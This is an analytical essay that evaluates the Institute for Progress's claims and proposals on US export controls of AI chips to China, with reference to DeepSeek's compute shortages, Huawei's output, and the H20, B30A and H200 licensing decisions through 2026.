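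Users quoted in TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026) said DeepSeek began rationing its free service in mid-November 2026. Yicai's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reports that some users reached a daily limit in under two hours. DeepSeek also cut the maximum message length to about 40,000 characters and closed long conversations after a week of inactivity, or three days in some cases. The limits appeared a day before Washington announced, on 16 November, that it would stop overseas data centres from supplying advanced computing power to Chinese companies, so that rule is unlikely to have caused them.

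Rapid growth explains part of DeepSeek's shortage of computing power. 冀 (2026) reports in *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* that weekly use of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 15.8 trillion tokens in mid-September to 59.2 trillion two months later, more than any other model. Free users bring in no revenue and DeepSeek offered them no subscription, so it had a commercial reason to limit them first. Developers who paid for access were under separate rules. But DeepSeek blamed a lack of computing power in its notices, and its service had failed at least five times since October, once for five hours. The shortage looks real, though an American company growing as fast might have had one too.

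By then DeepSeek no longer relied on Nvidia alone. In December 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* reported that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash. This weakens Fist's argument that dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage, at least for inference. It does much less to weaken the claim that compute is scarce, because DeepSeek was still turning users away.

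Sources disagree about how good Huawei's chips are. According to the leaked minutes, its newest large system is comparable with Nvidia's in performance and price, while the Council on Foreign Relations judged the best American chips about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and expected a seventeenfold gap by 2027. Both could be right, since a system can compensate for weaker chips by linking more of them. Huawei's main constraint, according to the minutes, is production capacity. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cited an IFP estimate that Huawei's output that year would amount to only 1 or 2 per cent of American capacity. Separate export controls contribute to this constraint by restricting the machines that Chinese factories need.

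### Whether the controls were the main or only obstacle

Fist's boldest claim, that the controls were the "main — and perhaps only — obstacle" to Chinese parity, had little support when he made it. His testimony cites IFP's own action plan, in which IFP used the same words while asking for more money for BIS and gave no further argument. A few paragraphs earlier, IFP called access to chips the largest American advantage over China in AI and quoted Liang's 2024 remark as support.

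The phrase "perhaps only" is hard to defend. In the leaked minutes, Liang says that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all its new funding, more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), on compute. He had previously said that money was never a problem. In a 2026 comparison of American and Chinese AI strategies, Brookings likewise attributed Chinese developers' lack of compute to both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Dmitri Alperovitch nevertheless told the House Select Committee that April that compute, not cash, was "the binding constraint."

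In partial defense of IFP's view, the controls make chips more expensive for Chinese buyers, so some of what looks like a shortage of money is a shortage of chips. Higher prices cannot explain a spending gap this large, and nobody has separated the effects of the two shortages.

The claim that the controls were the main obstacle is more plausible, but it also has critics. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* put the American stock of AI chips at 14.3 million and the Chinese stock at 4.6 million, but argued that national totals matter less than whether one Chinese company can gather enough chips in one place. According to its evidence, China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs, which then used around 100,000 GPUs. If so, the obstacle would be partly organisational.

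The evidence from 2026 suggests that China had not managed this concentration, or that the concentration required had changed. In November, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Electricity supply did not explain the gap, since China has plenty.

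Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but argues that this matters less because progress now depends increasingly on better algorithms and cheaper inference, and Chinese developers have adapted. The record on efficiency partly supports this argument, but the argument does not explain why Liang, whose company uses compute more efficiently than almost any other, was still asking investors for more chips.

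The best test is whether China fell further behind as the hardware gap grew. In April 2025 Fist put DeepSeek about eight months behind, while an unnamed American executive told the House Select Committee that the overall American lead was closer to three. The leaked minutes of 2026 give 12 to 18 months. Taken at face value, these figures show the lag growing on roughly the schedule that Heim and Huang and the Foundation for American Innovation had predicted. But they come from people with different interests who were measuring different things, so the apparent trend supports IFP only modestly. The minutes also record DeepSeek's aim of cutting the lag to three to six months despite the chip limits. If it did so while working mostly on Huawei hardware, that would be strong evidence against IFP's claim.

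## What IFP proposed and what Washington did

IFP believed that limited access to chips still held China back and that Washington had been slow to restrict chip exports. It therefore mostly proposed ways to improve foresight, strengthen enforcement and close gaps in the rules. Over the following twenty months, the government adopted measures similar to some of these proposals and decided directly against others.

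### Proposals after DeepSeek

Fist blamed Washington's surprise at DeepSeek on a lack of technical staff. He wanted a government team that could predict what an unreleased foreign model would do, interpret the specifications of foreign chips, and advise on the technical limits in export rules. Its members would need experience with the largest models. He told Congress that the people who build those models are often in their twenties, while the median federal scientist or engineer is over 45. He suggested putting the team in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), because it can hire flexibly, pays relatively well and already had a small AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, partly in line with his proposal, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the job of assessing foreign as well as American AI systems.

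IFP asked Congress to give BIS the extra $32 million the bureau had requested for 2025. It noted that smugglers had moved a single shipment of AI chips worth almost twice the bureau's budget for enforcing export controls. IFP also suggested licence fees and a whistleblower reward fund financed by fines on companies that break the rules.

In the same plan, IFP conceded that broad bans have drawbacks. In the short term, they can weaken American firms in the markets the bans close off, and in the long term, push global supply chains away from American technology. Bans also have no effect on a chip once someone has smuggled it. IFP therefore proposed that when BIS tightened a limit, it should exempt chips with features that make smuggling or misuse harder, giving chipmakers a commercial reason to add them.

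IFP wanted first to tighten an exception that let companies in most countries buy up to 1,700 H100-class chips without a licence. A smuggler with 60 shell companies could use it to buy about 100,000 chips. IFP proposed a much lower cap in suspected smuggling hubs, with the full 1,700 available only for chips that can verify their location. To do this, a chip answers a signal from a server at a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the two. IFP considered this check hard to fake and precise enough to show whether a chip had left a permitted country. An owner could still take a chip offline, but BIS would have reason to investigate a buyer whose chips regularly went offline.

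In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended that agencies explore location checks on advanced chips. This closely matches the advice IFP had submitted for the plan. But the match alone does not show that IFP's advice led to the recommendation, because more than 10,000 others had also submitted advice and members of Congress had already introduced a bill to require such checks.

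### The case against the H20

IFP's most urgent proposal concerned Nvidia's H20, a chip that is weak at training but strong at inference. R1 had shown why this mattered, because reasoning models need so much inference both in training and in use. IFP argued in *The H20 Problem* that the export rules were written when inference played little part in building leading models, and did not yet account for its larger role.

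IFP put the H20's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it fetches data from memory, at 4.0 terabytes a second, against 3.35 for the banned H100. That is 19 per cent higher, almost exactly the 20 per cent advantage that IFP claimed for the H20 at inference. The advantage should hold where memory is the bottleneck, but not when a model processes a long prompt, where arithmetic speed matters more and the H100 is far ahead. IFP proposed restricting data-centre chips with more than 2 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, compared with 1.6 for the best Chinese chip.

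The order came from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent and was worth at least $16 billion. IFP estimated that this would buy 1.33 million H20s at about $12,000 each, which would have more than doubled China's stock of them. IFP also called the order more than six times the size of Colossus, the 200,000-chip cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, though it acknowledged in a footnote that Colossus used H100s. An H100 is 6.7 times faster at arithmetic, so the whole order would have roughly equalled Colossus for conventional training, though IFP's comparison is much more accurate for inference.

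### The supercomputer claim

IFP argued that the sale was probably already illegal. US rules forbid exporting such chips to China if the exporter knows, or has reason to believe, that the buyer will use them in a supercomputer. The rules count any system as a supercomputer if it can perform 200 quadrillion single-precision (32-bit) operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculated that 2,703 H20s would reach that speed and fit easily into the space. The three buyers would have had to split their order among almost 500 separate clusters to stay legal. IFP added that Tencent and DeepSeek had probably already broken the rule.

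The figure of 2,703 is based on counting a format called TF32 as single precision. TF32 rounds numbers before multiplying them, which makes it faster than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. IFP lists the H20 at 74 trillion operations a second in TF32 and 44 trillion in the ordinary format. Using the 44 trillion figure raises the limit to about 4,545 chips and lowers the number of clusters to about 290. The argument from the size of the order still holds, since hardly anyone would choose to build 290 small clusters.

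The claim about Tencent is weaker. IFP took an estimate of 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for training Tencent's model Hunyuan-Large and concluded that a legal cluster would have needed four to nine months. But a footnote gives 67 to 151 days, which fits a limit of 4,545 chips. IFP then compared Tencent with DeepSeek, whose V3 was about the same size. The main text mistakenly says V3 took four months to train, which would make the comparison worthless because it equals IFP's minimum for a legal Tencent cluster. The appendix has the right figure, under two months, which helps IFP's case. But DeepSeek's speed is poor evidence of Tencent's, and Tencent has not disclosed how long its training took. It is also uncertain whether Tencent trained the model on H20s. IFP relied on an outside analysis and on Tencent's published instructions, which mention H20s only for fine-tuning, the later adjustment of a trained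 model.

IFP showed no calculation for DeepSeek. Nvidia lists the H800 at about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, so the 2,048 chips that trained V3 can perform about 137 quadrillion, which is below the limit. In TF32 the same cluster would reach about five times the limit, so whether the accusation holds depends on which format the rule counts.

### The H20 licence and its reversal

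IFP published the paper on 15 April 2025. The same day, Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence for H20 exports to China because of the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer. IFP said in an editor's note that this matched its own assessment and made its first recommendation unnecessary. But the government had notified Nvidia on 9 April, so the paper cannot have caused the decision. IFP had also cited reports that new H20 rules might be ready. Its March plan had asked for the same restriction early enough to have had some effect, but the timing alone does not prove that it did.

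In July the US government announced that it would grant the licences after all, and it later approved H20 exports in limited quantities. Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20, ostensibly to promote Chinese chips.

### The argument for selling chips

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, defended the return of the H20, arguing that the United States should not hand Huawei the whole Chinese market when Nvidia could compete for much of it with a weaker chip. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a broader case. In a podcast interview in April 2026, he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe the reasoning behind this position in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), which is that tighter controls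 would speed up China's efforts to supply itself and the United States would lose the chance to keep Chinese developers dependent on American compute.

IFP responded in October 2025 with *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, which cited estimates that Huawei's output that year would be only 1 to 4 per cent of American production. It argued that Chinese companies would buy everything Huawei could make whether or not Nvidia competed, so American chips would add to China's supply without replacing Chinese ones. Beijing could also guarantee Huawei a market by barring foreign chips from some uses, which IFP expected it to do.

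This reply is strong while Chinese factories cannot meet demand, but less convincing over a longer period, when Chinese developers may settle on Huawei's hardware and software. IFP itself had conceded in March that bans can push supply chains away. For the long term, it relied on a different measure, a ban by the United States and its allies on all sales to China of deep-ultraviolet immersion machines, which print the circuits of advanced chips. At the time, China could still buy some older models that were good enough for AI chips.

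### The estimate for the B30A

The chip at issue that October was the B30A, a Blackwell-generation chip Nvidia designed for China. It would reportedly have half the performance of the leading B300 at about half the price, and more than 12 times the processing power of the H20. Because developers can link many chips together, IFP estimated that a Chinese company could match an American B300 cluster at about 20 per cent higher cost. It warned that selling the B30A to China would cut the American lead in new compute from 31 times to less than 4 times.

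IFP expected American chip companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, and Chinese companies 167,000. It assumed that American buyers would get three quarters of the American chips that did not go to China, or about 5.17 million if none did, which is 31 times the Chinese figure. In IFP's conservative sales scenario, China buys 26 per cent of Nvidia's planned output, the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the 2022 controls. That adds about 1.13 million B300 equivalents to China's supply and reduces the American lead from 31 times to 4.0 times. If factories cannot expand to meet the extra demand, American buyers lose some chips and the lead falls to 3.3 times.

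The table gives the American lead in compute acquired during 2026 under each of IFP's assumptions.

| Scenario | If production can expand | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ban, no smuggling | 31× | 31× |
| Ban, with 4% of American chips smuggled to China | 11.7× | 11.2× |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's chips | 4.0× | 3.3× |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's chips | 2.4× | 1.7× |
| China buys 45% of all American AI chips | 1.6× | China leads by 1.1× |

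IFP's headline comparison is between open sales and a ban that nobody evades. Even without B30A sales, smuggling at the rate IFP estimated for 2024 would reduce the American lead from 31-fold to about 12-fold, so approving the B30A would cut it by a factor of three, not eight. The 31-fold figure also depends heavily on IFP's small estimate of Chinese production. If China made twice as many chips as IFP expected, the lead under a perfect ban would be about 15-fold, while the lead with conservative sales would fall only from 4.0 to 3.5. These ratios cover a single year's new chips; IFP put the American lead in existing AI supercomputers at about fivefold.

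The lead shrinks severely under any of these assumptions, so none of this justifies selling large numbers of B30As. In November 2025, a few weeks at most after IFP's report, the administration decided against exporting the chip, as IFP had wanted. Timing is again the only established link between the report and the decision.

### The H200 and its licences

On 7 December 2025, IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* warned against exporting the H200, an upgraded H100 with almost six times the processing power of the H20. IFP calculated that Chinese companies could use H200s to match American training clusters at about 50 per cent extra cost. It also calculated that unlimited sales would reduce the American lead in new compute from at least 21-fold to between 1.3- and 6.7-fold, depending on Chinese demand and on whether American companies could use a fast low-precision mode that only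 Blackwell chips have. Shortly after IFP published the report, news came that the Commerce Department would allow the exports.

In January 2026, BIS replaced what had amounted to a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Applicants had to show that the exports would not reduce supply to American customers, that the Chinese buyers had screening procedures, and that the chips had passed independent testing in the United States. The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. The supply condition addresses IFP's concern that chips for China would use up scarce factory capacity, though many others had also raised that concern.

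On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records and announced the release in the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS had approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell. Some of the buyers were on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing, as CNA reported in *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

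Few of these chips arrived at first. The records, dated 11 May, label the approved sales "Approved, not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case, according to James (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle (2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*).

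IFP had predicted that Chinese restrictions on Nvidia's chips would be brief or narrow, because China could not meet its own demand without those chips. H200 sales started slowly, which counts against that prediction if Beijing's reluctance was a large part of the reason. This is at least as big a problem for Huang and Sacks, because a plan to keep China dependent on American chips only works if Beijing lets enough of them in.

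### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries without importing any. BIS filed a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides the computing power of more than about 760 H100s to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already exceed this threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

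The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American companies. It formally removes most of the January 2025 AI diffusion rule, which the Trump administration had said that May it would not enforce.

In March 2025, IFP named Malaysia and Singapore as suspected smuggling hubs. But licence requirements for whole countries are closer to the broad approach whose drawbacks IFP had described than to its own plan to ease limits on chips with location checks. BIS (2026) stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

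Better evidence supports IFP's view that BIS needed to know where chips went after export. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. China counts imports by where they were made, so its figure includes servers that arrive through third countries. Many of those are ordinary, unrestricted servers, but the ones that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which points to AI hardware. Much of the evidence behind the estimate is private, and it comes from SemiAnalysis, which sells data on this market.

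Goujon and Reynolds estimated how American policy might affect the country's lead over China in compute by 2030. They compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad, so their ratios are not comparable with IFP's 31. In their first scenario, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud providers. The ratio peaks at 7 in 2027 and falls to 5 by 2030, or to 3 if China succeeds in expanding its chip production. In the second, Washington enforces its limits on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. The ratio in 2027 is then 12 instead of 6. By 2030 it reaches 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only 5 if production grows quickly.

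Rhodium Group thinks Washington is more likely to take a muddled path between the two, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep it from committing to either. Rhodium's figures support IFP's preference for strict enforcement, though the benefit is much smaller if China learns to make chips in large numbers. By 2030, limits on chipmaking machines may matter at least as much as whether any particular Nvidia chip is sold to China.
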